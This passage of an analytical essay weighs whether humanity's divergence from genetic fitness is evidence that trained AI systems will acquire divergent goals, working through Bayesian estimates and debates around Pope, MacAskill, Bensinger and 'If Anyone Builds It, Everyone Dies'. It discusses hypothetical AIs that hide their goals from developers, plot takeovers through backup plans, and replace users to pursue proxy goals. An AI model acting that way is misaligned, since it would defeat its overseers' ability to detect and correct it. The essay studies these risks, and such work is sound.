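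The critic also thought the result was nearly inevitable, because if tiny mutations have no preferred direction, only the slope of the fitness function can give the average step a direction. Almost any method of guessing and checking would pass the same test. This seems right, and it limits what the proof can add to the proposed causes. The proof supports the point that neither process favors one of two goals with the same score, which was hardly in doubt. It does not show which goals are easy to encode, because that depends on whether the numbers describe a genome or a network.

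The model also leaves out sexual selection, culture and learning within a lifetime, so the proof doesn't reach the wants that people learn.

### Whether the comparison predicts anything else

Some critics of the argument ask what else the comparison with evolution has predicted about neural networks. One critic knew of no advance in deep learning inspired by the comparison, but could list several that came from studying brains, including convolutional networks, whose design draws on the visual system, and experience replay, in which an AI learns from stored memories.

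Defenders have answered with a list of parallels. A species that adapts closely to one habitat does badly elsewhere, and a network can fit its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. A species that moves to a new environment tends to lose structures it no longer needs, and a network that learns a second task often forgets the first. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic lose out to ordinary bacteria when the drug is absent, and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs usually perform worse overall.

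The critic objected that people had drawn these parallels after the fact, and that some didn't fit well. One was that evolution and gradient descent both have a best rate of change. But developers usually lower a network's learning rate during training, and the critic knew of nothing similar in evolution. A defender replied that more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates, so a clever person could have predicted the falling learning rate, though nobody seems to have done so. The defender also demoted his parallel between sudden improvements in networks and bursts of evolutionary change, after the critic argued that such improvements were not typical of deep learning.

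Counting inspirations is also an imperfect test because, as the same defender pointed out, researchers can publish a new network design borrowed from the brain, but not a general fact that everyone already knows.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* provides better evidence against the objection. It studies programs that improve a solution by mutation and selection, and proves that a class of them based on a biological model of evolution is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in certain settings. The paper then uses this equivalence to apply insights about each method to the other, including one about transfer learning, in which developers adapt a trained network to a new task. The comparison has therefore been useful for something other than predicting misalignment. But the paper applies both methods to neural networks, so its success is evidence that the two search methods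 are alike, not that brains and networks acquire similar goals.

The objection is weaker against the mechanism reading than it first appears. The proposed causes imply nothing about which training algorithm is fastest, so failing to predict this is not evidence against them. They don't imply the parallels with antibiotics and forgotten tasks either, so those parallels don't support them. The account based on computational demands does lead to a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalising a network for using more computing time will make proxies more likely in any network that searches for plans. Developers could test this by training such networks with and without the penalty and comparing their goals. The result would be evidence about AI regardless of what happened in human evolution.

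## Whether the human case is evidence of a shared cause

A general cause that makes outer optimisers produce goal divergence would help explain why humans don't pursue fitness. But the human case supports such a cause only if humans would have been less likely to diverge without it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, denies that they would have been. He argues that humans diverged for a known reason, which is that evolution selects learners and each of them has to start learning from scratch. AI training lacks that structure, so in his view the human case is not evidence about AI.

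Pope applies this argument to two outcomes. One is the sharp left turn, a predicted event in which an AI's capabilities suddenly become general but its earlier alignment fails to carry over. The other is goal divergence, in which an AI acquires the wrong goals. People easily confuse the two because both appear in human history. Our species went from stone tools to space flight very quickly by evolution's standards, and it ended up wanting things other than fitness. In an AI, though, either the sudden gain in ability or the wrong goals could occur without the other.

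### The leap in human capabilities

Pope attributes the human leap to culture, through which people pass on part of what they have learned along with their genes. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and its young get only its genes, which selection has barely changed.

He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. The number of updates in one generation is then

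2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Selection updates the gene pool once per generation. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, that still amounts to more than 100,000 updates per generation, so Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, and he thinks the brain's update probably counts for more.

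On this account, brains had always learned quickly, but nearly all of that learning was lost until people could pass it on, so human brains didn't have to improve suddenly.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of training millions of tiny networks and deleting each one. He doubts that OpenAI spent as much on all its tuning of GPT-4 as on the final run. He also cites a training method that runs one learning process inside another, where the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer. That ratio is far below a billion, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

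Developers train each new model from scratch, which looks like the same kind of waste, but Pope argues that reusing the earlier work would add little because each leading model uses so much more computing power than the one before. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, recovering all the computing power used on earlier models would add 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11%, to the newest model's total.

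Some of his readers thought that AI learning still has a serious bottleneck. One argued that a person who learns a new theorem can start using it in other proofs, while a network trained on the steps of a proof gets better at those steps but can't use the theorem as freely. Another observed that GPT-4 doesn't retain what you explain to it when you open a new chat. Others replied that people also forget most of what they hear once, and that a model can use a new fact well while the fact is in the text it is given. If the bottleneck is real, removing it might produce a jump in capabilities, but that conclusion would rest on how networks learn, and human history would add little to it.

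Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast anyway. AIs might speed up AI research or collect their own training data, for instance by running biology experiments. He expects either to produce smaller jumps than culture did in humans. He also expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working through those jumps, because techniques developed for one network design have usually needed only ordinary engineering to work on the next. Fast progress would be a sharp left turn only if alignment also failed.

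### Why humans diverged from fitness

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the temptation to pair gradient descent with natural selection and the trained model with the brain. Pope rejects this pairing because a brain keeps learning, and people today learn from modern surroundings, not ancestral ones. He compares ancestral and modern brains to two networks with the same design but different training data, which nobody would expect to behave alike. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, the same trained agent faced the new levels.

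This is a good objection to using condoms and sweeteners as examples of what a distribution shift does to a finished system. Even people who were already adults when the contraceptive pill arrived were still learning when they took it up. But the objection doesn't remove the divergence, which Pope calls "near-total". He considers it easy to predict from evolution's two levels, since brains learn from rewards that aren't defined in terms of fitness. Pope's earlier post, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, adds that evolution couldn't directly reward a concept that ancestral humans didn't have.

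So Pope thinks humans were almost bound to diverge, whether or not a general cause exists. His argument also depends on his other premise, that developers are not in evolution's position. If they too could reward only rough stand-ins for what they wanted, the cause he identifies would also operate in AI training. Pope replies that developers can reward the behaviour they want and step in when an AI starts learning the wrong thing, which evolution never did while a child was growing up.

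One critic found this less comforting than Pope did. He wrote that if a learner's goals depend so heavily on its data and training conditions, developers who train ever more capable systems on new data and by new methods should expect the goals to keep changing. Pope didn't understand the complaint, because he couldn't see where else a system's goals would come from. They seem to agree that training determines the goals but disagree about how well developers can choose the training. The human case can't settle that disagreement, because nobody designed modern childhoods to make people pursue fitness.

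### The exploding cars

Pope illustrates his argument with a story about car makers whose prototypes are still weak. Someone warns that more powerful cars will tend to explode, although none of the prototypes has exploded yet, and cites an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes did. An investigation finds that "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with landmines instead of hubcaps.

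Other manufacturers can avoid this failure by not using landmines, and Pope thinks they would be wrong to infer that cars in general tend to explode. EVO-Inc.'s records could even mislead them about a real danger. A manufacturer trying to stop fuel tanks from catching fire in a crash might read about supersonic fragments and put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not prevent the fire.

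He draws from the story the general rule that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and it doesn't apply to AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. Ruling out illustrations seems too strict, since water in pipes can illustrate electric current even though different forces drive the two.

Pope later restated his case in terms of likelihoods. He reads Soares as giving the human leap a probability of about 1 if some general cause produces such leaps and about 0 if no such cause exists, which would make the leap overwhelming evidence for a general cause. Pope puts the probability at about 1 in both cases, so his likelihood ratio is about 1 and he doesn't count the leap as evidence either way.

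He also described how evidence from human evolution should inform predictions about AI. Researchers would build separate causal models of human evolution and AI development, then use the human outcome to revise whatever is uncertain in the first model. They would carry those revisions over to the second model only for factors that appear in both, and see whether its predictions change. This resembles Steel's stage-by-stage comparison of rats and people.

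A factor shared by the models of human evolution and AI development can have very different effects in each. One of Pope's examples is that a stronger optimiser running for more steps makes more progress. In AI development, this predicts that larger training runs will keep producing better systems, as they have so far. In human evolution, it predicts an abrupt leap, because culture suddenly made about a billion times more learning count. His other example is the hypothesis that agents do what their training rewards. He considers this mostly good news for AI. For humans, whose surroundings differ from one generation to the next, it predicts that modern people will behave very differently from their ancestors. Human history could therefore make someone more confident of both factors without making them more worried about AI.

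But the procedure doesn't guarantee Pope's conclusion. Suppose both models include the assumption that a search with limited resources usually settles on a proxy. If the human outcome makes that assumption more probable, the forecast for AI gets worse. Whether the human outcome makes it more probable depends, again, on how likely humans were to diverge if the assumption is false.

Pope accepts some comparisons with biology. Brains learn without gradient descent, so he concludes that other learning rules can compete with it, at least in brain-like networks. Brains also need far less data than GPT-4 did, so he infers that more data-efficient designs exist. He draws these lessons because he thinks learning in brains and in artificial networks shares some causes, which play similar roles in both.

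### Whether Pope's conditions are too narrow

Pope argues that to repeat the human leap for the same reasons, developers would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose own training signal does not refer to human values. They would also have to give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer process and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to fitting landmines as hubcaps, because it would be a foolish way to build even an AI that nobody wanted to align.

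Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which prompted a response from the critic who had not been reassured by his account of training. The critic thought Pope's conditions were far too strict. In his view, an inner learner would be just as dangerous if developers created it by accident. It might not need a billionfold advantage, only a large enough advantage in the abilities that matter. It could also be dangerous under supervision if that supervision was too weak. Natural selection, for example, does limit culture, because a religious order whose members have no children can grow only by recruiting, but many cultures have still become very bad at reproduction.

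The critic thought there was something to learn even from EVO-Inc, the car company in Pope's story. If a company that used landmines as hubcaps had dominated the market and built the world's best cars, that would be worth knowing before trusting other companies to avoid obvious dangers. Pope replied that this assumes the clowns and the other manufacturers fail for common reasons, which he denies. He can stipulate that in a story he invented, but he has to show that evolution and AI developers don't fail for common reasons.

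Pope answered that he meant the list to cover only a sharp left turn with the same causes as the human one, not every way an AI's goals could go wrong. That is a fair answer, but it means that developers who meet none of the conditions have ruled out only a sharp left turn with those causes.

A more recent exchange considered whether the listed conditions apply to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One reader suggested that such a model comes close to meeting them, because it does a lot of thinking between updates. Someone sympathetic to Pope saw two differences from evolution. Developers can train on the reasoning itself, whereas selection has no access to what an animal learned in its lifetime. A model also keeps what it knows about human values from one problem to the next, while each newborn has to start again. But the same person expected developers to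 let the reasoning drift away from readable language, and so lose the first advantage.

### If humans had pursued fitness

In his other reply, the critic imagines a history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He wrote that it would be crazy if seeing such a history didn't change our expectations about AI at all. Since it would have made us more optimistic, the history we actually see must make us less so.

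By the rules of probability, a person's present estimate of a risk must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible observation, weighted by how likely she thinks each observation is. If one observation would lower her estimate, the opposite one must raise it. One of Pope's defenders broke this rule by granting that a humanity devoted to fitness would greatly strengthen the case for optimism while denying that actual humanity is any evidence against it. Actual humanity must be some evidence against optimism, although the rule doesn't determine how much.

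Pope replied that the imagined world is close to impossible. It would contradict almost all his models of how optimising processes gain capabilities, and his view of AI would then depend on whatever models replaced them. The critic didn't find that world so strange, and thought he could write a novel about a society that honours people for maximising their fitness. Another reader answered that the novelist would have to ignore or hide major inconsistencies in that world.

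The critic conceded that if the human outcome was certain enough in any case, nobody should cite it as evidence, and people should discuss the mechanisms that made it certain. He thought people bring up evolution because most listeners don't find those mechanisms obvious without it, which would make the human case an illustration of them.

### How far the observation moves an estimate

To see what is at stake, let C be the hypothesis that outer optimisers have a shared cause of goal divergence, and give it a prior probability of 30%. Suppose that C makes human divergence 95% probable, and let q be the probability that humans would have diverged without it. After observing that they did, the probability of C is

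0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × q)

| Probability of divergence without the shared cause (q) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of C, given that humans diverged | Probability of C, if humans had pursued fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 80% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 45% | 4% |
| 95% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

Three people could agree on the prior and on what the shared cause would do, yet reach estimates of 80%, 45% and 30% from the same species because they disagree about q. To narrow the gap, they would have to argue about how evolution works, not about whether humans really diverged.

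The bottom row shows what statisticians call explaining away, in which an observation stops being evidence for one cause once another is enough to account for it. Here, Pope's account of selection and fresh learners gives the sufficient cause.

The bottom row seems to contradict the critic, since there even a humanity devoted to fitness would have left the estimate at 30%. But a small change in the numbers makes room for both sides. Suppose human divergence was certain with the shared cause and 98% probable without it. Observing the divergence then gives

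0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 0.3 / 0.986 = 30.4%

If humans had pursued fitness instead, the probability of C would have dropped to zero, because C makes that outcome impossible. So the critic is right that seeing humans pursue fitness would have changed our minds completely, and Pope is right that what we actually observed should barely change them. Both can be right because humans had only a 1.4% chance of pursuing fitness (0.7 × 0.02). Similarly, parents whose daughter phones every Sunday learn almost nothing from each call, but would worry a great deal if she missed one.

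The drop to zero depends on the assumption that C makes divergence certain. If C made it only 99% probable, finding that humans were devoted to fitness would have lowered the estimate to about 18%, and observing actual humans would raise it to 30.2%. The exact figures therefore greatly affect how much we would have learned if humans had been devoted to fitness, but we learn almost nothing from actual humans in either case.

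### How well anyone understands the role of culture

Pope's account of human history weakens the case for a shared cause only to the extent that the account is plausible. An AI safety researcher who also responded to the prize called it something between "speculative" and "wrong". Many animals pass information to their young by means other than genes, such as teaching, chemical signals from the mother before birth, and the dams that beavers leave behind. In two regions of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand movement and when it watches another perform it, so they seem suited to learning by imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and the means were so common, the researcher found it suspicious that so much of the benefit should have remained unused until humans.

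He suggested that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary search, which ran on many brains at once, much faster than genetic evolution, and found fire, language and trade. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. Human ancestors might have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits long before anyone found the right ones. The leap would come when someone did, and measuring how much parents could teach their children would not have predicted it. If human history was like that, AI systems might also find something that causes a sudden change.

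A reader replied that these other channels are far weaker than speech. Young beavers inherit a dam without learning how to improve it, and an animal that imitates a movement doesn't learn why it works. This weakens the researcher's examples, but it doesn't establish what changed in humans. Another commenter noted that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and for most of that time had tools only moderately better than its relatives' tools. Farming then began independently in six parts of the world within a few thousand years. He guessed that the brain had been reorganising in the meantime. If so, the learners had improved as well as the means of passing on what they learned.

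The calculation can include the researcher's doubts. We can assume a 30% prior for a shared cause of sudden leaps that would have made the human leap certain. We can also assume that, without this cause, the leap had a 98% probability if Pope's account of culture is right and 10% if it is wrong, and that whether his account is right is independent of whether the shared cause exists.

| Prior confidence in Pope's account | Probability of the leap without a shared cause | Probability of a shared cause, given the leap |
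|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 30% |
| 90% | 89% | 32% |
| 50% | 54% | 44% |
| 0% | 10% | 81% |

Someone who is 90% confident in Pope's account can therefore ignore the human leap almost as safely as someone who is certain the account is right. At 50% confidence, the leap begins to matter. Because the commenters disagree about basic facts of prehistory, 50% is easier to defend than 90%.

These doubts weaken Pope's explanation of goal divergence less, because it depends on the rewards that brains learned from, whatever part culture played. The researcher says that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours. If so, Pope's explanation would wrongly predict divergence in other species too, because every animal that learns is also a fresh learner with built-in rewards, and q for humans would have to be lower than he thinks. But other animals look aligned mainly in their behaviour.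 Their goals are no closer to fitness than people's are, as the hatchling turtles show, and Pope's explanation predicts this.

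## From divergent goals to an estimate of risk

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants to sweep instead of wanting clean floors. Its owner would find dust scattered over the kitchen and send it back to be retrained. An AI with an equally wrong goal could do far more damage if it ran a country's power stations and hid what it wanted. Both systems diverge from their training objective, so knowing that an AI will diverge doesn't tell us which kind to expect.

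Someone who is sure that AI systems' goals will diverge from the training objective therefore still has to judge how far and in what direction they will diverge, whether developers will notice and be able to correct them, and how much harm an uncorrected AI would do. Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued about all of these questions in 2025, and about how much of this human evolution can settle.

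### Size and direction

It is hard to say how far even humans have diverged. A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compared human birth rates with those expected by chance and with the maximum possible, and thought that whether humans count as aligned is a matter of interpretation. But the same reader would probably call an AI misaligned if it had a similar relationship to its training signal.

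One critic of the book argued that evolved creatures have normal preferences, since people eat ice cream and don't drink jet fuel. Someone replied that we call ice cream normal because people like it. The critic then adopted a better standard, comparing our preferences with what an observer of our ancestors would have expected. By that standard, it is a little odd that descendants of people who liked sugary berries like ice cream, but it would be very alien if they spent their lives eating as much sugar as they could survive. On this view, the human case suggests that AI systems will have strange preferences but not bizarre ones.

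A small departure from the intended goal can still have large effects. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to be a helpful assistant that comes to want something like cheerful responses from users. Once it is smarter, it invents interactions that it likes even more. Replacing berries with ice cream hurts nobody, but users might suffer a great deal if an AI replaced them in the same way.

MacAskill points out that natural selection strongly rewarded desires to replicate and gain power, but developers can train an AI away from them. Human ambition may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI will want. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says the danger in the book is that a powerful AI, indifferent to people rather than malicious, could destroy them because they were in the way of something it wanted more. Another reviewer objected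 that this assumes goals without limits, and that most people's aims in life don't require them to conquer the Earth.

### Where evolution enters the book's argument

The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. *IABIED Book Review* divides the case into four claims: general intelligence is extremely powerful, people are likely to build a superintelligence soon, aligning it is extremely difficult, and a misaligned one would cause human extinction. The story of the two aliens supports only the claim about alignment, and it is just one of the arguments for that claim. The book also argues that human values are a tiny target among all possible goals and that alignment resembles notoriously hard engineering projects such as space probes.

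In his review, MacAskill accepts that evolution shows "you don't automatically get what you trained for" in new situations. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how difficult alignment is, because no one was trying to make creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, while AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can also test an AI widely, look inside it, and shape its mind in detail during training, whereas natural selection could only act on random genetic variation.

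Testing and inspection would help developers notice a wrong goal, and detailed shaping might prevent or correct one. These advantages could greatly reduce the risk even if divergent goals remained common.

A defender of the book replied that MacAskill had left out most of its argument. In the defender's reconstruction, evolution and a series of AI examples show only that training affects preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. The book calls the unexpected effects "complications". These alone would imply only that alignment isn't trivial and that fools shouldn't attempt it.

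Yudkowsky and Soares then add that some complications are hard to spot and some are hard to patch. They also expect some to appear only after an AI has thought and learned a great deal, has reflected on itself and changed, or has built other AIs. They rely on these premises to conclude that developers have no realistic chance of removing every complication with current levels of understanding. They write that they would make a weaker claim if all the complications showed up early and had easy solutions.

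If this reconstruction is right, MacAskill and the defender largely agree about what evolution shows but disagree about the added premises. The defender concedes that the chapter supports the claim that complications are hard to spot only briefly, with examples, and doesn't support the claim that they are hard to patch. The defender relies instead on the odd behaviour of language models described elsewhere in the book, which is evidence about AI rather than evolution.

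### One training run or the whole process

The defender also objected that MacAskill compared evolution with the whole process of building an AI, when the book compares it with a single training run. A single run here means gradient descent on a set of training data, without people examining the results and making adjustments.

Another reader thought this was unfair to MacAskill. This reader said that the book never carefully separates a single run from the whole process, and that very few people would read its argument as covering only single runs. If it does, the reader argued, the book needs to explain what happens when developers examine intermediate results and adjust the training. The defender couldn't remember the book explaining this either, but didn't think a general audience needed it, because anyone who accepts that wrong goals are hard to recognise from behaviour, and that patches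 often fail in new situations, can work out what such adjustments would achieve.

The risk depends on the share of released systems that have a wrong goal, which can be much smaller than the share of training runs that produce one. Suppose that 80% of training runs produce a wrong goal, and that developers find and fix 70% of those before release. Then only 24% of released systems have a wrong goal (0.8 × 0.3), and a reader who took the 80% from an argument about single runs would overestimate the risk. But the faults in those remaining systems would have escaped every check, and they might be more dangerous than the ones the developers caught.

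Rob Bensinger of MIRI makes a similar point about corrections in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He uses evolution to illustrate that the link between a training target and the eventual goals of a much smarter mind is complex by default. He also restates the argument without evolution, saying that training for success tends to produce many internal drives whose combined effect in training is success. He says current systems show signs of such drives, and that developers' fixes tend to hide the symptoms without fixing the causes. He expects developers to find many shallow patches that look convincing but fail under pressure.

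Bensinger also discusses the disloyal general who receives his army gradually. If engineers could read the general's mind and stop him from wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, their fix would still have to work once he had enough soldiers for one, and they could not have tested it under those conditions. By then, an AI would probably have changed in important ways besides gaining power.

### Whether developers get more than one chance

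Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), replies that this requires a sharp break between the systems developers can study and the one that could kill everyone. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, she expects developers to have several chances to learn from their mistakes.

Collier originally described a sudden runaway burst of self-improvement as central to the book. Bensinger replied that in the book's disaster story, the AI stops improving at around human level. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, Collier agreed that her wording had been too extreme, but she still thought the scenario needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

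How much gradual progress helps depends on what developers can learn from weaker systems. Suppose they study five generations of AI before a dangerous one, and each gives them an independent 50% chance of discovering a serious flaw in their methods. They would miss it all five times with a probability of

0.5^5 = 3%

If the flaw appears only in an AI that could win a conflict with humanity, developers will learn nothing about it from the five generations. Collier's objection is strong against flaws that earlier systems reveal, but much weaker against flaws that appear only once an AI has the power to take over. Zvi, who mostly defends the book, calls the likely period of years when AIs are between ordinary and exceptional human ability "a major source of hope".

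### Multiplying the probabilities

The risk from goal divergence is a product of three probabilities:

risk = P(divergence) × P(developers fail to correct it in time, given divergence) × P(great harm, given an uncorrected divergence)

The size and direction of the divergence and the AI's power all affect the probability of great harm. Noticing and correcting a divergence belong together because developers have to do both. If they notice 80% of divergences and can fix seven out of eight of those, they correct 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%, and leave the other 30% uncorrected.

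For illustration only, take a 50% probability of divergence, a 30% probability that developers fail to correct it and a 40% probability that an uncorrected divergence does great harm. The risk is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%

If this person became certain that the AI would diverge, her estimate would rise to

1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%

If the human case is evidence only about whether AI systems diverge, it can't raise her estimate of the risk above 12%. Under Laplace's rule, a single observed divergence raises the probability of divergence from 50% to 67%, which raises her estimate of the risk only from 6% to 8%.

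The next table applies the same change to people who differ only about what follows divergence.

| Failure to correct × great harm | Risk before the human case | Risk after it | Risk if divergence were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × 0.4 | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| 0.7 × 0.8 | 28% | 37% | 56% |
| 0.95 × 0.95 | 45% | 60% | 90% |

The human case raises each person's estimate by a third, but the difference between 8% and 60% comes entirely from their views about correction and harm. Even people who are certain of divergence can therefore disagree widely about the risk. In a comment on Bensinger's reply, MacAskill described the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". Someone certain of divergence could reach the bottom of his range by setting the two later probabilities at 10% each, and the top by setting them at 80% and 50%.

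Disaster is nearly certain only if all three probabilities are high. For three equal probabilities to multiply to 90%, each has to be about 97%. Bensinger had said that present alignment work is insufficient, not irrelevant, and MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all alignment work would be insufficient, including work done with the help of AIs at about human level. A reader asked why anyone should be confident that it would be *sufficient*. That seems fair to ask of anyone who thinks the risk is negligible, but a person in the middle of MacAskill's range doesn't need to be confident either way.

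### What can go wrong with a product

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a longer calculation of this kind in his review of the book. He gave a 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them if they do, and a 70% chance that better methods work if ordinary training fails. If those fail too, he gave a 60% chance that a near-disaster leads people to shut the AIs down, and otherwise a 20% chance that the AIs can't defeat humanity anyway. The probability that nothing prevents disaster is then

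0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that this reasoning is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People who break an event into stages tend to choose moderate probabilities for each one, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely. The same method can also make an event look likely. Harms imagines someone who divides survival into a hundred years and gives humanity a reassuring 99% chance of getting through each, which results in a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

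People also forget to revise the later probabilities after assuming that an earlier stage went badly. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, AI systems diverge 90% of the time and developers who face a divergence fail to correct it 50% of the time. If it is easy, both figures are 10%. The averages are 50% and 30%, as in the example above, and multiplying them by a 40% chance of great harm gives 6% again. But an AI that has diverged is much more likely to come from the world where alignment is hard. The correct calculation treats the two worlds separately:

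0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 9.2%

The 30% was an average over the worlds with and without divergence, but the formula requires the probability *given divergence*, which is 46%. Bentham's Bulldog said that he had made each of his probabilities conditional on the earlier failures, but Harms doubts that he revised them enough.

Another mistake is to overlook other ways AI could cause disaster. An AI can do great harm while perfectly pursuing its training objective. Harms writes that an AI trained by slaveholders to earn their approval would learn to argue for slavery. People could also use an obedient AI to do harm. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of disaster from misuse at about 8%, higher than his estimate for misalignment.

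Including these routes makes the human case matter less. If an AI that doesn't diverge still carries a 5% risk, the total in the illustrative example is

0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 8.5%

Certainty of divergence would still raise it to 12%, but that is now an increase of 3.5 percentage points instead of 6.

The probability of great harm has several routes inside it too. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that the book strings together improbable steps, in which AIs build biological weapons, blackmail everyone in their way and escape the authorities' notice. Zvi replied that the AI in the book has backup plans and expects many of its moves to fail. If an AI has four independent ways to seize power, each with a 20% chance of success, at least one works with a probability of

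1 − 0.8^4 = 59%

Marcus could answer that a failed attempt warns people. If the AI has to try one way at a time, and half of its failures lead people to stop it for good, its chance of success drops to

0.2 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³) = 32%

Whether people would stop an AI after a failed attempt depends on how governments and companies respond. Human evolution has no parallel to this, because no one was supervising it.

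### Whether the human case can inform the later probabilities

Human goals did not obviously diverge from fitness until people had contraception and other modern technology. If systems with divergent goals generally look fine until they gain many new options, developers who test them early will see no problem. The human case could then raise the estimated probability that developers fail to correct a divergence, as well as the probability that one occurs.

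Take the person who started at 6%. Suppose she gives a 25% probability to the idea that divergence usually stays hidden until late. If it does, she expects developers to fail to correct it 60% of the time, and otherwise 20% of the time. Her overall figure is

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3

If the timing of human divergence favoured the late-appearance idea by a likelihood ratio of 3, the idea's probability would rise to 50% and the chance of failure to 40%. Her estimate of the risk would then rise from 6% to 8%, even if the probability of divergence stayed at 50%. If divergence were certain, the estimate would be 16%, above the earlier limit of 12%.

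A ratio of 3 is hard to justify, though, because nobody was testing early humans. A scientist who gave sucralose to foragers 30,000 years ago could have found out in an afternoon that they liked sweetness without calories. Without such tests, human divergence would have become obvious late even if a tester could easily have found it early, so its lateness does little to distinguish between the two possibilities.

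Some human wants would have been harder to discover because they show only in situations the scientist could not have created, such as a forager ruling an empire. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI will have divergent goals of this sort, which show only in situations that developers can't stage safely or convincingly. Human history gives some reason to think such cases exist, but it doesn't show how often modern tests would miss them. To estimate that, researchers would need trained systems with known wrong goals, and teams who look for those goals without being told what they are. They would also need to check whether the faults the teams miss tend to appear when a system gains new abilities.

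The human case is even less informative about correction. Nobody has tried to bring human wants back into line with fitness, so there are no successes or failures to count. Selective breeding includes some attempts at correction, but the animals can't understand what the breeder is doing.

What people have done to other species is evidence about harm. *IABIED Book Review* uses humanity's transformation of the world as an existence proof that general intelligence is powerful, and Zvi notes that people destroy many things they are indifferent to, and even some that they like. But this harm doesn't depend on human goals having diverged from genetic fitness. People who wanted only to spread their genes would also have cleared forests for farmland, possibly more of them.

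This evidence is therefore relevant to any very capable AI whose goals leave people out, whether those goals came from divergence or from a badly chosen training objective. Using it in the product requires reasons to think that an AI will gain a comparable advantage over people and will care about them as little as people care about the animals in a field they are about to plough. People with the same advantage over animals also keep pets and set aside nature reserves.

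## What the human case adds once trained systems can be observed

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people should stop citing evolution because there is now better evidence about how AIs behave. It gives the example of war casualties. Most wars have fewer than a million, which is a reasonable starting point for a guess about the next war. But nobody would use that fact to conclude that the Russo-Ukrainian war has had fewer than a million, because even uncertain reports from that war are much better evidence than an average over all wars. In 2005, the paper says, a broad analogy may have belonged in a reasonable guess about whether AIs would do what people want, but today researchers can train systems and watch how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

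### Screening off

Direct evidence screens off indirect evidence when it makes the indirect evidence irrelevant. Suppose a woman carries one copy of a rare gene variant. Her daughter has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and her daughter's child a 25% chance. If a test shows that the daughter doesn't have the variant, the grandmother's copy no longer affects the estimate for the child, since it could have reached the child only through the daughter. With T for the outcome, D for the direct evidence and E for the indirect evidence,

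P(T given D and E) = P(T given D)

In the war example, the average still affects the estimate, but the reports affect it far more. Suppose 95% of wars stay below a million casualties, odds of 19 to 1. If the reports from one war are 1,000 times as probable for a war above a million as for one below, the odds that it stayed below fall to 19 to 1,000, or about 2%. Someone who started from 80% instead of 95% would end at 0.4%, so both would conclude that the war almost certainly passed a million.

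Defenders of the argument from human evolution can reply that they worry about AI much more capable than any that exists. Such an AI is like the next war, from which there are no reports yet, and the critic accepts that past wars are a fair starting point in that case. Current models would then be like recent wars, which are a better reference class than all wars but can still mislead.

The strength of this reply depends on how closely future systems will resemble current ones. Suppose tests on current models lead someone to put the probability of goal divergence at 20% for any future system that resembles them in the relevant ways. For a system that doesn't, she falls back on her earlier estimate of 67%, up from 50% before she applied Laplace's rule to the human case.

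| Probability that future systems resemble current ones | Estimate without the human case | Estimate with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 90% | 23% | 25% | 2 points |
| 50% | 35% | 43% | 8 points |
| 10% | 47% | 62% | 15 points |

She also needs a reason to think that systems unlike current models will resemble humans. If she expects them to differ because of a new training method, human evolution may be no better a guide than current models. The human case is more relevant if she expects them to differ because they will have many more options than any tester could offer, since industrial technology also gave people new options.

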